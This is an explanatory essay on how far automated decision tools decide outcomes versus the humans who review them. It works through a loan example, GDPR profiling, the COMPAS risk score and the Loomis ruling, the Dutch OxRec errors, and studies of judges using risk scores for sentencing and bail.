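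The scale suits selecting and carrying out better than the earlier stages, where the degree of automation depends on how much of the raw material still reaches the person. In *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, Davis and Schwemer (2023) use the example of a tool they call LEGALESE, which finds similar past cases for an official deciding, say, a benefit claim. The official still makes the decision, but the tool selects the precedents she reads.

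Both the scale and the stages have critics. Shneiderman (2020), a computer scientist, separates levels of automation from levels of human control and argues that designers should aim for high levels of both. For example, a bank could automate all its loan paperwork and still let a loan officer reopen any file and reverse any result. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with machines, agree with a colleague that models of this kind may not describe what operators do in complex systems. That would be a serious problem for an engineer predicting how operators will react to a new tool, but it matters less for identifying which steps a program carries out.

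### One loan application

A self-employed gardener asks an online bank for £12,000 to replace her van. With her permission, the bank's program fetches her credit file and the last six months of transactions on her current account. It doesn't fetch the maintenance contract she signed last week, because it isn't in any database.

The program then analyses this information. It puts her income at £2,100 a month and her spending at £1,750, which leaves £350. A four-year loan at 9 per cent would cost her about £299 a month, so she could just afford it. But in the data-driven part of the process, a statistical model compares her record with those of past borrowers and estimates a 12 per cent chance that she will fail to repay.

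The bank has set a threshold of 10 per cent, so the program recommends refusal. A loan officer sees the recommendation and decides. She can refuse the loan, offer a smaller one, or approve the full £12,000 after phoning the gardener and hearing about the contract. The program then sends the letter or transfers the money. This is level 5 on the scale because the program acts on its recommendation only if the officer agrees.

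A bank with branches might divide the work differently. A clerk interviews the gardener, types in her answers, and has to follow the yes or no on the screen.

| Stage | Online bank | Branch bank |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Program | Clerk |
| Analysing it | Program | Program |
| Selecting a decision | Loan officer | Program |
| Carrying it out | Program | Clerk |

At the online bank, a person decides whether to lend to the gardener, though she may never speak to anyone there. At the branch, she spends half an hour with someone, but no person makes the lending decision.

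### What the officer can still decide

The online bank's officer has the authority to reach any decision, but whether she can do so in practice depends on how the bank has set up her screen and her working day.

The threshold determines which loans she has to treat as exceptions. An applicant at 9.9 per cent reaches her with a recommendation to lend and one at 10.1 with a recommendation to refuse, though their risk is almost the same. Scores can also differ for reasons unrelated to the applicant. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reports that in an early 2026 test of two recruitment products, identical submissions got inconsistent match scores. On one product, the difference was large enough to turn an interview into a rejection. A conventional credit model gives the same figure for the same facts, but those facts depend on choices such as which months the program covers. Gardeners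 earn less in winter, so the six months to March would make this gardener look poorer than the six months to September.

The system can also set the default, the option that takes effect unless the officer changes it. Suppose her screen opens with "refuse" already selected. She can confirm it with one click, but to approve the loan she has to write a justification and send it to a manager. If confirming takes a minute and overriding takes twenty, one approval takes her as long as twenty refusals.

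A ranking matters most when money or places run out. Say the bank has funds for ten loans this week, forty applications are waiting in order of score, and the officer approves every other one she reads. After twenty applications, she has lent all the money. The other twenty applicants get nothing, although nobody has read their applications.

Time limits can have a similar effect without any ranking. If she has sixty files to review in a seven-hour day, she has seven minutes for each. If reading six months of transactions properly takes twenty minutes, she can do it for only twenty-one applicants, with no time left for the other thirty-nine.

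### Cases that no officer sees

Many organisations also use a program to decide which cases reach an officer. Hofmann (2021), in *An Introduction to Automated Decision-Making (ADM) and Cyber-Delegation*, observes that public bodies rarely automate a procedure from beginning to end. They mostly use automated systems early on, to choose what to investigate and to help investigate it, and the results can settle much of the decision in advance.

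Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, examine this problem as multi-stage profiling. A program assesses each person at an early stage, and the result determines what happens to the case next. Some later steps may be automated and others human. Binns and Veale raise five complications for the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions. One is that a process may have adequate human input in general while some of the people it assesses get none. Another is that an early automated step can rule out an outcome despite later human input.

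Suppose that 1,000 people apply to a bank for loans, and its program rejects the 800 with the highest estimated risk. An officer reads the remaining 200 files, rejects 150 and approves 50. The program alone made 800 of the 950 refusals, about 84 per cent, but the bank can still truthfully say that an officer approved every loan. An inspector who sampled the officer's files might find careful work in all of them, but the sample would include none of the 800 applications that the program rejected.

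A more generous officer wouldn't help those 800 people. If she approved every application she read, the bank would make 800 refusals, all of them automated. The automated share falls only if she sees more of the people who might be refused. If the program had removed 200 applicants and the officer had rejected 750 of the other 800, the total would still be 950 refusals, but only 21 per cent would have been automated.

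This also shows why it can be hard to tell where the decision is made, another of Binns and Veale's complications. The same program scored all 1,000 in the same way, but its score determined the outcome for the 800, while the officer decided the other 200.

The 800 refusals are automated decisions, even if the bank has good reasons to automate them. At seven minutes a file, the officer would need nearly seventeen working days to read all 1,000. If the score is any good, she would have refused most of the 800 anyway, and her time is better spent on the closer cases. But if she would have approved one in ten of them, then 80 people missed out on a loan, more than the 50 who got one. The bank can't easily tell how many refusals were mistakes, because nobody read those files and it never lent to the applicants, so it has no record of whether they would have repaid.

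Some participants in the Revealing Reality study saw benefits in "light-touch" filtering early in recruitment and worried more about automated assessments and final decisions. They may not have realised that an early filter can reject most applicants, because they had a limited understanding of how these systems work and "light-touch" doesn't suggest a program that removes four applicants in five. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, is stricter about early stages. Under its guidance for recruiters, *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies*, a tool counts as decision support only if a person makes every decision about whether a candidate goes on to the next stage.

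It also matters which outcomes the program can decide alone. ETIAS is the EU's travel authorisation scheme for visitors who don't need a visa. *When is a decision automated?* explains that, under the scheme's rules, software issues the authorisation if its checks find nothing and a national official takes over if they find something, so only approvals are automated. If the bank did the same, its program would approve 800 people and the officer would refuse 150 of the other 200. A person would decide every refusal, but the program alone would decide 800 of the 850 approvals, or 94 per cent, and few of those 800 people would complain.

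Being passed to a human can itself be a burden, though. *When is a decision automated?* describes a Home Office tool, in use since 2019, that rates couples green or red to detect sham marriages. A red rating can lead to interviews, visits to the couple's home and a delay of up to seventy days before the wedding. Officials do the investigating, but a genuine couple has already been harmed by the rating by the time they are cleared.

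Even a tool that only sorts files can affect the results. The Home Office defended its visa streaming tool as "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". According to the same article, applicants of certain nationalities were more likely to be refused and waited longer for an answer. This doesn't prove that the sorting caused the refusals, but it easily could have. Suppose one application in five, in every group, contains an error that justifies refusal. If officers find all the errors in the files they examine closely and half the errors in the rest, the refusal rate will be 20 per cent for the closely examined group and 10 per cent for everyone else, even though a person makes every decision. In her review of Binns and Veale's article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Mireille Hildebrandt thought their point about such influences was perhaps the most significant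 of the five. A law that covers only the final decision leaves out the earlier automated steps that influence the person making it.

### Approval and veto

At levels 5 and 6, the program proposes an action and a person can stop it. If the person does nothing, the program carries out the action at level 6 but not at level 5.

Suppose the program recommends fifty refusals a day and the officer can check thirty. If she must approve each refusal before the program sends it, twenty files a day pile up, and after five days 100 applicants are still waiting for an answer. If the program instead sends each refusal after twenty-four hours unless she vetoes it, there is no backlog, but 100 refusals go out unchecked every five days.

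The approval rule is safer for someone facing a refusal, but it may be worse for someone likely to get a loan, because a gardener without a van loses work every week she waits. Some actions can't wait for approval. A bank that wants to block a stolen card at two in the morning has to let the program act first and have somebody review the block later.

The two arrangements also leave different records. An approval shows that a named person agreed at a certain time, although she may have clicked through fifty files at once. The lack of a veto doesn't show whether she read the file and agreed or never looked at it.

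Vetoing a decision also gives an officer less power than making it. Blocking a refusal doesn't grant the loan, because somebody still has to choose between lending the full £12,000 and a smaller sum. Once the program has acted, she can only try to undo what it did. The bank can withdraw a refusal letter, but by then the gardener may have borrowed the money elsewhere at a higher rate.

### Executing a decision somebody has already made

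Organisations often automate the last stage, carrying out the decision, even where people do everything else. When the officer approves the van loan and a program transfers £12,000, the program is executing a decision the officer made about this applicant. If the money goes to the wrong account, the bank has to correct the payment but doesn't need to reconsider the loan.

The IAPP article that separates deciding from executing uses "execution" more widely. One of its examples is a website that accepts only credit cards issued in the United States. Another is a recruitment filter that removes candidates with less than three years' experience, after a hiring manager has chosen and advertised that requirement. In both cases, people set a precise rule in advance, and the software only checks whether someone meets it. The article distinguishes these from a tool that rates candidates, because that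 software makes its own assessment.

There is some sense in this, since a candidate who reads the advertisement can predict the result, and a human assistant with the same instructions would normally reach it too. But the manager decided about a class of people, and nobody has considered this particular candidate. The programmer may also have had to fill gaps in the rule, such as whether part-time years count in full. The article itself mentions that Saxony's data protection commissioner, in a report for 2019, counted the automated filtering of job applicants as automated decision-making even when the criteria were predetermined.

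The same argument would cover only part of the bank's refusal when its program removes an applicant at 12 per cent without showing her file to anyone. A committee chose the 10 per cent threshold, so the program is carrying out the committee's decision when it compares 12 with 10. But the 12 came from a model of past borrowers, and neither the committee nor the applicant could have known it before the model ran.

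## What does a sentencing risk score decide, and what is left to the judge?

A judge who receives a risk score is in much the same position as the bank's loan officer. A program has analysed the facts, and she chooses the outcome, which may be years in prison. The best-known American program of this kind is COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. The company Northpointe, now called equivant, designed it to help corrections staff place, supervise and treat offenders. Courts later began to use it at sentencing, and in 2016 Wisconsin's highest court ruled on Eric Loomis's challenge to that use.

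### From the interview to the bar chart

Before sentencing, a Wisconsin judge can order a presentence investigation report on the offence and the offender's history, and a COMPAS report may be attached. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), COMPAS uses facts from the criminal file and an interview with the defendant. Loomis's COMPAS report listed 21 questions and answers, which recorded twelve earlier arrests, four new charges or arrests while on probation, and at least five returns to custody while on parole.

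The program weights such answers and combines them into a raw score. Northpointe treats its weights as a trade secret, but developers usually set such weights by fitting a formula to the records of past offenders. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) describes how researchers built one COMPAS scale, for release before trial rather than sentencing. They used "subject matter knowledge" to pick 38 candidate variables from the full assessment, much as Burgess had chosen his factors.

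A raw score means little by itself, so the program compares it with the scores of a *norm group*, a large sample of people who have gone through the assessment. If the norm group has 10,000 members, the 1,000 with the lowest raw scores make up the first *decile*, the next 1,000 the second, and so on up to the tenth. Northpointe (2012) offered agencies several norm groups when they set up the system, including people under community supervision, jail inmates, prisoners and a composite.

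The choice of comparison group can change a person's score. For example, a man might have a raw score higher than that of 75 per cent of people on probation but only 55 per cent of prisoners. He gets an 8 if the program compares him with probationers and a 6 if it compares him with prisoners. *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, a draft from Wisconsin's Department of Corrections, examined this issue using 17,593 assessments from community corrections and 3,546 from prisons. Until then, the department had compared both populations with the composite group.

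The judge sees a bar chart showing the risk of reoffending before trial, of reoffending in general and of violent reoffending, each on a scale from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three.

Much of this method is public. A 2012 field guide from Northpointe has sections on converting raw scores to deciles, interpreting the deciles and choosing norm groups. The main secret is how the program weights the answers. Loomis could check that he had twelve arrests and not eleven, but he couldn't work out whether the twelfth had raised his score from 7 to 8.

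### What "high risk" means for one defendant

On a scale like this, "high" is a rank. It means that the defendant scored above most of the norm group, not that he will probably commit a crime. Finding that probability requires tracking what happens to people with each score. DCJS, New York State's criminal justice agency, did this in a study of its probation version of COMPAS. The rearrest rate was 9.1 per cent in the lowest decile and 64.1 per cent in the highest. By label, it was 16.9 per cent for low risk, 32.7 for medium and 53.8 for high. Rearrest rates clearly rose with the risk label, but nearly half of the people labelled "high" had no new arrest.

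The New York study also reports an AUC of 0.71. AUC is a common measure of how well a score ranks people. Here it means that a randomly chosen person with a new arrest would have a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Results elsewhere were mixed. The Wisconsin Supreme Court cites a 2007 review for California's prison department that found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A 2010 study for the same department found that the general scale met the conventional AUC standard of 0.70, but the violence scale did not.

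Suppose that 60 per cent of past defendants with a certain score were arrested again within two years. If conditions stay the same, about 60 of the next 100 defendants with that score will be too. A judge who took the score to mean "this man will reoffend" would be wrong about the other 40 or so, and the score would not help her identify them.

The 60 per cent also depends on how someone grouped the defendants. Say that 40 of the 100 have steady jobs and 18 of those (45 per cent) are arrested again, compared with 42 of the 60 without (70 per cent). A man with a steady job is then in a 60 per cent group if the model ignores jobs and a 45 per cent group if it counts them. Both figures are correct, but they describe groups he belongs to and are not facts about him in the way that his height is.

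Group rates are still relevant to individuals. If a judge knows only a man's score, the 60 per cent rate for people with that score is the sensible estimate for him. A judge who expects someone with twelve arrests to be arrested again soon is also generalising from other people, but less precisely. The objection to applying group rates to individuals is stronger when the judge knows more than the score. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections warns that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never been violent. The department expects staff to disagree with the score in about one case in ten, and the vendor's guide encourages them to override it when they do.

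Even a perfect prediction of reoffending would leave most of the sentencing decision to the judge. Few people would give a shoplifter with twenty convictions a longer sentence than a man who killed his business partner, though the shoplifter may be almost certain to steal again and the killer may be very unlikely to commit another crime. American courts usually recognise four purposes of punishment: deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and keeping dangerous people away from the public. A risk score is relevant to the last and, along with the separate list of needs in a COMPAS report, to rehabilitation. It doesn't measure blame, and the judge must still decide how much weight to give each purpose.

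### Choices made before the hearing

Before the chart reaches the judge, other people have made several choices, including what to predict. Nobody can count all the crimes people commit, so developers use a substitute such as arrests, which include some innocent people and miss many guilty ones. According to Stanford's factsheet, the data for the pretrial scale could also miss felonies that unsupervised defendants committed outside Kent County. A defendant who committed one might have counted as a success. The type of offence also matters. If 60 per cent of a group have a new arrest for any offence but only 15 per cent for a violent one, a judge will think quite differently about the group depending on which figure she sees.

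Someone also has to decide which scores count as high. For its scale on failing to appear in court, Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. It calls 1 to 4 low because those scores are clearly below average. This compares a person with other people but doesn't address how much risk a court should accept. If the company had started "high" at 9, everyone with an 8 would be labeled medium risk.

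An agency can also set different cut-offs for different groups. The Bureau of Prisons' *Cut points used when calculating an inmates Risk of Recidivism* sets separate cut-offs for men and women on a tool that the federal government uses on prisoners rather than at sentencing. On the tool's general scale, a score of 45 classifies a man as high risk but a woman as medium risk.

| Choice | Who made it |
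|---|---|
| Which facts to consider | Researchers, for the Kent County scale |
| How to weight the answers | Northpointe |
| Which norm group to use | The agency, from the company's options |
| Where "high" begins | Northpointe for the COMPAS scale above; the Bureau of Prisons for its own tool |
| Which tool to use | Wisconsin's DOC, which chose COMPAS for the whole state in 2012 |

Labels can also affect groups unequally. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) investigated COMPAS for the news organisation ProPublica in *Machine Bias*. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares predictions for more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what happened over two years. Black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be rated too high, and white defendants were more likely to be wrongly rated low. Northpointe disputed the analysis. Its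 rebuttal, cited in Villasenor and Foggo's *Artificial Intelligence, Due Process, and Criminal Sentencing* (2020), claimed "predictive parity", which means roughly that people with the same label reoffend at the same rate in each group.

Both claims can be true at once. Suppose that in each of two groups, 60 per cent of people labelled high and 20 per cent of people labelled low are arrested again. In group A, 50 people in 100 are labelled high, so 40 are arrested again and 60 are not. Of those 60, 20 were labelled high, or one in three. In group B, 25 people in 100 are labelled high, so 30 are arrested again and 70 are not. Of those 70, 10 were labelled high, or one in seven. The label predicts equally well in both groups, but people who are not arrested again are more than twice as likely to have been labelled high in group A as in group B.

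### The case of Eric Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse County charged Loomis with five offences and said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the rest, but the plea agreement let the judge consider them.

The presentence report warned that risk scores should not determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecution nevertheless cited Loomis's high scores as factors in choosing the sentence. Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment. Horne imposed two consecutive sentences totaling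 six years in confinement and five under supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that using the score violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. He said first that he couldn't test the score's accuracy because the company kept its formula secret. The justices answered that he had the same copy of the report as the judge, could check the answers listed in it, and could argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong. Loomis also claimed a right to be sentenced as an individual. The justices said that a score might breach this right if it determined the sentence, but that alongside other evidence it gave the judge more complete information.

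Finally, Loomis objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. He thought the program might treat being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men. The court held that taking sex into account made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that Horne relied on his sex in sentencing him. It upheld the sentence.

The ruling lets judges use COMPAS as one relevant factor in diverting low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and setting the terms of probation or supervision. Judges may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

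These rules are hard to apply together. Suppose two men have committed the same offence and would both normally go to prison. The judge diverts the one with a low risk score and sends the one with a high score to prison. She has followed the first permission, but the score has also made the difference to who is in prison, which looks very much like what the first prohibition forbids. She could say that she imprisoned the second man for his offence and used the score only to spare the first. That may satisfy the rule, but the distinction makes little practical difference to the second man.

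The court also required a written notice in every presentence report that includes a COMPAS assessment. Besides these limits, it has to tell the judge that:

- the company has kept the weights and the calculation secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have asked whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk;
- the comparison is with a national sample that nobody has checked against Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating;
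- COMPAS was not made for sentencing.

The justices expected the list to change as new research appeared.

### A factor that is not determinative

The judgment depends heavily on the finding that the score did not determine Loomis's sentence. Horne said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS, and the justices concluded that he had given it little or no weight. Loomis's lawyer accepted that he wouldn't have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned the score. He argued that a judge should never consider it, even if there were other good reasons for the sentence.

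Critics can also argue that the judge didn't need the score if it changed nothing, and that if it did affect the sentence, it helped put a man in prison through a calculation he couldn't examine. The word "determinative" obscures this problem because it can mean either that a factor is enough on its own to settle the outcome or that the outcome would have been different without it.

In an artificial example, a judge rules out probation when her concerns total at least ten points. She gives five to the offence, four to the record and two to the risk score, for a total of eleven. The score is her least important factor and could not rule out probation on its own. But without it the total would be nine, and the defendant would get probation. The score therefore changed the outcome, even though the judge had other reasons for the sentence, as the court requires.

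The defence of the ruling is that this is true of any factor in a close case. A probation officer's impression or a victim's letter can also decide the outcome, and judges have always weighed such things without a formula. A score that agrees with the rest of the evidence can also give a judge more confidence in a decision without changing it. This is a good answer to the objection that a factor has no proper use unless it changes the result. The defence is less convincing about secrecy, since a defendant can ask a probation officer why she formed her impression.

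Treating the score as confirmation is also a problem, because COMPAS risk scores draw largely on criminal history, which the judge has already read. If a defendant's twelve arrests worry her, a score of 9 that counts those arrests gives her much of the same evidence again. In her concurring opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson cites a study in which a model using only four facts that any judge could find in the file (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests) performed as well as COMPAS.

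The ruling's reasoning therefore holds in Loomis's case if Horne's account is right, but it is weaker as a general safeguard. The main evidence that the score made no difference was the judge's own statement, made while defending a sentence he had already passed. He may well have been correct, but people can't always tell what influenced them, and experiments can test this better than a judge's memory. The court didn't ask judges to write down a provisional sentence before looking at the chart, though this would leave a better record.

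Two members of the court saw some of the danger. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, though a judge who weighs a score and is persuaded by it has arguably done both. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to explain on the record how relevant the tool was and to describe its strengths and weaknesses. Her proposal demands more of judges, but it is hard to carry out when the formula is secret. The justices repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. They had also refused, over Abrahamson's dissent, to accept a brief from Northpointe. Villasenor and Foggo propose that courts give defendants access to the formula and data under protective orders, which limit who may see the material.

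### Virginia and the Netherlands, 2025–2026

*Loomis* binds only Wisconsin's courts, and other states have different rules. By 2016, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment if the presentence report included one, while Indiana's highest court encouraged such tools but barred judges from using them to set the length of a sentence.

Virginia passed a statute on AI-based tools in 2025, and it took effect on 1 July, according to BillSponsor's *Virginia House Bill 1642* (2025). Its sponsor, Cliff Hayes, told WVTF that he wanted to prevent "over-reliance" on tools that can be biased and opaque (*State legislators wrestled with AI this session*, 2025). One text of the bill from the Virginia General Assembly prohibited decisions made "solely on the basis of a recommendation or prediction" from an AI-based tool. Both houses passed a bill with a similar rule, but the governor then proposed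 wording about a human decision-maker, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services. The Code of Virginia (2025) now requires the judge or other responsible official to make all such decisions, and prohibits making any "without the involvement of a human decision-maker".

The change matters when a judge reads only the score and follows it. The earlier wording would have forbidden this, but under the final wording she can say that she was the human involved. A court might hold that copying a score isn't "making" a decision, but that isn't in the statute. The statute is otherwise broad. It expressly covers decision support and applies from pretrial detention to parole. Defendants may raise any lawful objection to a tool's output, but the section doesn't require anyone to disclose the weights.

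In the Netherlands, probation staff used a tool called OxRec when they advised judges and prosecutors. *Inspectie berispt reclassering om algoritme over recidivekans*, a report by the news agency ANP, says that they used it about 44,000 times a year and that important settings came from data on Swedish prisoners, which were 16 to 24 years old. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), published by the Dutch justice inspectorate in February 2026, found that the software had not predicted correctly since its introduction in 2018. Without the errors, it would have put about 21 per cent of cases in a different risk category, usually a higher one. At 44,000 uses a year, that would be roughly 9,000 cases.

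The software had swapped the formula for prisoners with the one for people who were not in prison. It also gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of the published 0.571. Inspectors could find the second error because researchers had published the weights. A defendant with a COMPAS report can't make the same comparison, and checking his list of answers, as the Wisconsin court suggested, wouldn't reveal a swapped formula. Even with the weights published, the errors went unnoticed for years.

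The probation service suspended OxRec on 12 February 2026. It hopes to bring the tool back after repairs, which include examining whether using income and neighbourhood leads to discrimination. In answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), the Dutch lower house, the government confirmed that such facts correlate with reoffending, but that correlation doesn't settle whether the state may use them against someone.

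Dutch officials defended the tool much as the Wisconsin court had defended COMPAS. In a letter to parliament, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), the state secretary reported the probation service's view that OxRec was never decisive and served only as a "mirror" for professional judgment. The inspectorate was less sure that staff treated it that way. Staff had heard in an internal podcast that their own judgment without OxRec was no better than tossing a coin. The state secretary also wrote that nobody can now establish whether the errors changed any advice or sentence, because the advice always rested on human judgment, which can't be reconstructed afterwards.

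## Do people with the last word change the outcome?

Judges and officials with the last word often depart from a tool's recommendations, so the outcomes differ from those the tool would have produced alone. It is harder to tell whether they are better. The Dutch state secretary was probably right that nobody can reconstruct how a wrong OxRec score affected one defendant's sentence. But researchers can compare the decisions people made with and without a score across thousands of similar cases, and they have done so in several American courts.

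### Different, better or fairer

Suppose a tool recommends jail for 40 defendants, and the judge jails 30 of them and releases the other ten. She has changed the outcome for those ten. Assuming the aim is to prevent crime, she has improved on the tool if all ten stay out of trouble, but probably not if seven of them soon commit new crimes. Her exceptions could still be unfair, for example if she made them for white defendants but not for Black defendants with the same scores and similar histories.

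Court records can show how often judges depart from a recommendation. To assess accuracy, researchers also need to know what the defendants did or would have done, and to assess fairness, they need to know who got the exceptions. An agency that defends its software by reporting that staff overrule it in one case out of ten has shown that staff change some outcomes, but not that the changes make decisions more accurate or fair.

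The result also depends on the comparison. Researchers have to compare the judge's decisions with those the tool would have made alone to find out what she adds, and with those she would have made without the tool to find out what it adds. A judge who disagrees with the tool every day may still be making the same decisions she would have made without it.

### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using a risk score when sentencing people for nonviolent drug and property felonies. The score comes from a short worksheet that gives points for facts such as age, sex and earlier convictions. If the total is below a cut-off, the state's sentencing guidelines recommend replacing the usual prison or jail term with an alternative such as probation, drug treatment or a shorter time in jail. The judge may ignore the recommendation.

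Many judges departed from the worksheet's recommendation. In the 2016 fiscal year, 3,396 offenders scored as low risk, and judges gave 1,433 of them (42 per cent) an alternative sentence. They did the same for 23 per cent of the offenders who scored above the cut-off. Some judges gave alternatives to only 7 per cent of their low-risk offenders and others to as many as 85 per cent, so an offender's prospects depended heavily on the judge. Part of the variation had practical causes. Of the 85 circuit judges who answered a survey, seven in ten said that their area had too few alternatives, such as drug or mental health programmes.

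These figures don't show whether the score influenced anyone, because people with short records would probably have got lighter sentences anyway. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) tests this by comparing offenders just below the cut-off with those just above it. The two groups are almost alike, but only the group below the cut-off gets the recommendation, so a sharp difference in their sentences is probably due to the recommendation. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter.

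Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect by comparing offenders who were eligible for the score with offenders who weren't, before and after Virginia introduced it. If, for example, the share going to prison or jail had fallen from 60 to 55 per cent among eligible offenders and from 50 to 45 per cent among the others, they would have attributed none of the fall to the score, since the same fall happened without it. The actual net effect on both incarceration and sentence length was about zero. Judges had shifted prison and jail time from people with low scores to people with high ones.

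If judges had learned something new about risk from the scores, this shift should have reduced crime. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. One possible reason is that new crimes are hard to predict. Even under ideal conditions, the predictions explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in reoffending. Another is that prison made high-risk people more likely to reoffend, but the data didn't support this.

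Another reason is that judges were often lenient with young offenders. Youth is one of the best predictors of new crimes, so it raises the score, but courts have traditionally given young people lighter sentences because they consider them less to blame. After Virginia adopted the tool, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points and their sentence length by 12 per cent, both relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 points and 53 per cent.

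The judges therefore prevented most of the harm that the tool would have done to young defendants. Their leniency was a mistake if preventing crime is all that matters, but an improvement if a nineteen-year-old deserves less punishment than a forty-year-old. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe the same trade-off in the published version of their article. If judges had strictly followed the recommendations, incarceration would have fallen but sentences for young people would have increased.

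Virginia also introduced a score for sex offenders, which could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence. People just above its cut-off got sentences about 34 per cent longer than people just below it, yet sentences for sex offenders fell overall, which nobody seems to have planned. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges may have had less to fear from being lenient when they could point to a low score. In interviews, many judges said that they faced worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffended than for locking up someone who wouldn't have. This explanation is plausible, but the sentencing data can't confirm it.

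### Bail in Kentucky

Kentucky's experience suggests that judges may change their habits when they get a new tool, then return to their old ones. A 2011 law made risk assessment part of the decision whether to release someone before trial. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases from 2009 to 2016. Release rates rose sharply after the law took effect but soon began to fall, and the same thing happened after the state switched to the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in 2013. By 2015, judges were releasing a smaller share of defendants than before the 2011 law, and more defendants were missing their court dates. Stevenson found no detectable effect on racial disparities, partly because urban and rural courts responded differently.

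Other things changed in Kentucky during those years, so the tool may not have caused all of this. But judges who deferred to the tool would not have returned to their old practices while it was still in use. The state's highest court tried to hold them to the new policy. From 2013, a judge who demanded cash bail from someone with a low or moderate score had to give a written reason. Some judges wrote only "flight risk" or "danger".

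The way a tool presents its results also affects people's decisions. At one point between 2011 and 2013, the recommendations that Kentucky judges received changed while the risk predictions stayed the same, and the new recommendations themselves affected bail decisions. With a recommendation, a judge knows what other people think she should do about a risk, and she can cite it if the case goes badly.

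New Jersey adopted the PSA too, with a more structured framework for decisions, and its pretrial jail population fell from almost 9,000 in 2016 to about 5,000 at the end of 2018. But the state was also moving away from money bail, so the whole fall can't be attributed to the score.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoids many of these problems. For thirty months between 2017 and 2019, judges received the PSA at some bail hearings but not others. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the choice depended on case numbers that a court employee assigned in order, so it was essentially random. The PSA uses age and criminal history to estimate the risk that someone will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation for cash bail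 or for a "signature bond", which lets the person go without paying a deposit. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the defence lawyer sometimes described the person's job and family.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of these cases. They could calculate the recommendation even where the judge never saw it. Their counts give the following percentages:

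| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision differed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended release | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Judges agreed with the recommendation about 75 per cent of the time when they saw it and 70 per cent of the time when they couldn't. Deference can therefore account for only about 6 percentage points of the agreement. Seeing the recommendation moved some decisions towards cash bail and others away from it, and the overall rate of cash bail hardly changed.

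It is harder to say whether the decisions got better, because nobody can observe what the people who had to post bail would have done if bail had not been required. The loan applicants whom the bank turned down present the same difficulty, which researchers call the *selective labels problem*.

Random assignment gets around part of the problem. In a hypothetical example, people are randomly assigned to two groups of 1,000, and the same unknown number in each group, *N*, would behave well if released without bail. In the group without scores, the judge releases 600 people who behave well and 150 who don't. Her mistakes are those 150 plus the *N* − 600 people who would have behaved well but had to post bail, for a total of *N* − 450. In the group with scores, she releases 620 people who behave well and 130 who don't, so her mistakes are 130 plus *N* − 620, or *N* − 490, which means the scores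 prevented 40 mistakes whatever *N* is.

In the real trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing judges the recommendation did not significantly improve their accuracy on missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. They also found no significant improvement when they looked separately at white people, non-white people, men and women.

The tool would probably have done worse alone. Because it never decided cases alone, the researchers could only calculate a range for its error rate, using the best and worst assumptions about outcomes they couldn't see. Even so, following every recommendation would have led to substantially more needless cash bail than the judges' own decisions, especially for non-white people. The overall error rate for new violent crime would also have been higher.

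Anyone comparing the judges with the tool also has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. For missed court dates, the judges were clearly preferable if one needless demand for bail counted at least 1.63 times as much as one wrongful release. Below that, the data were inconclusive. For new violent crime, the judges were preferable even if a needless demand for bail counted only 0.35 times as much, though few people would weigh it so lightly against a violent crime.

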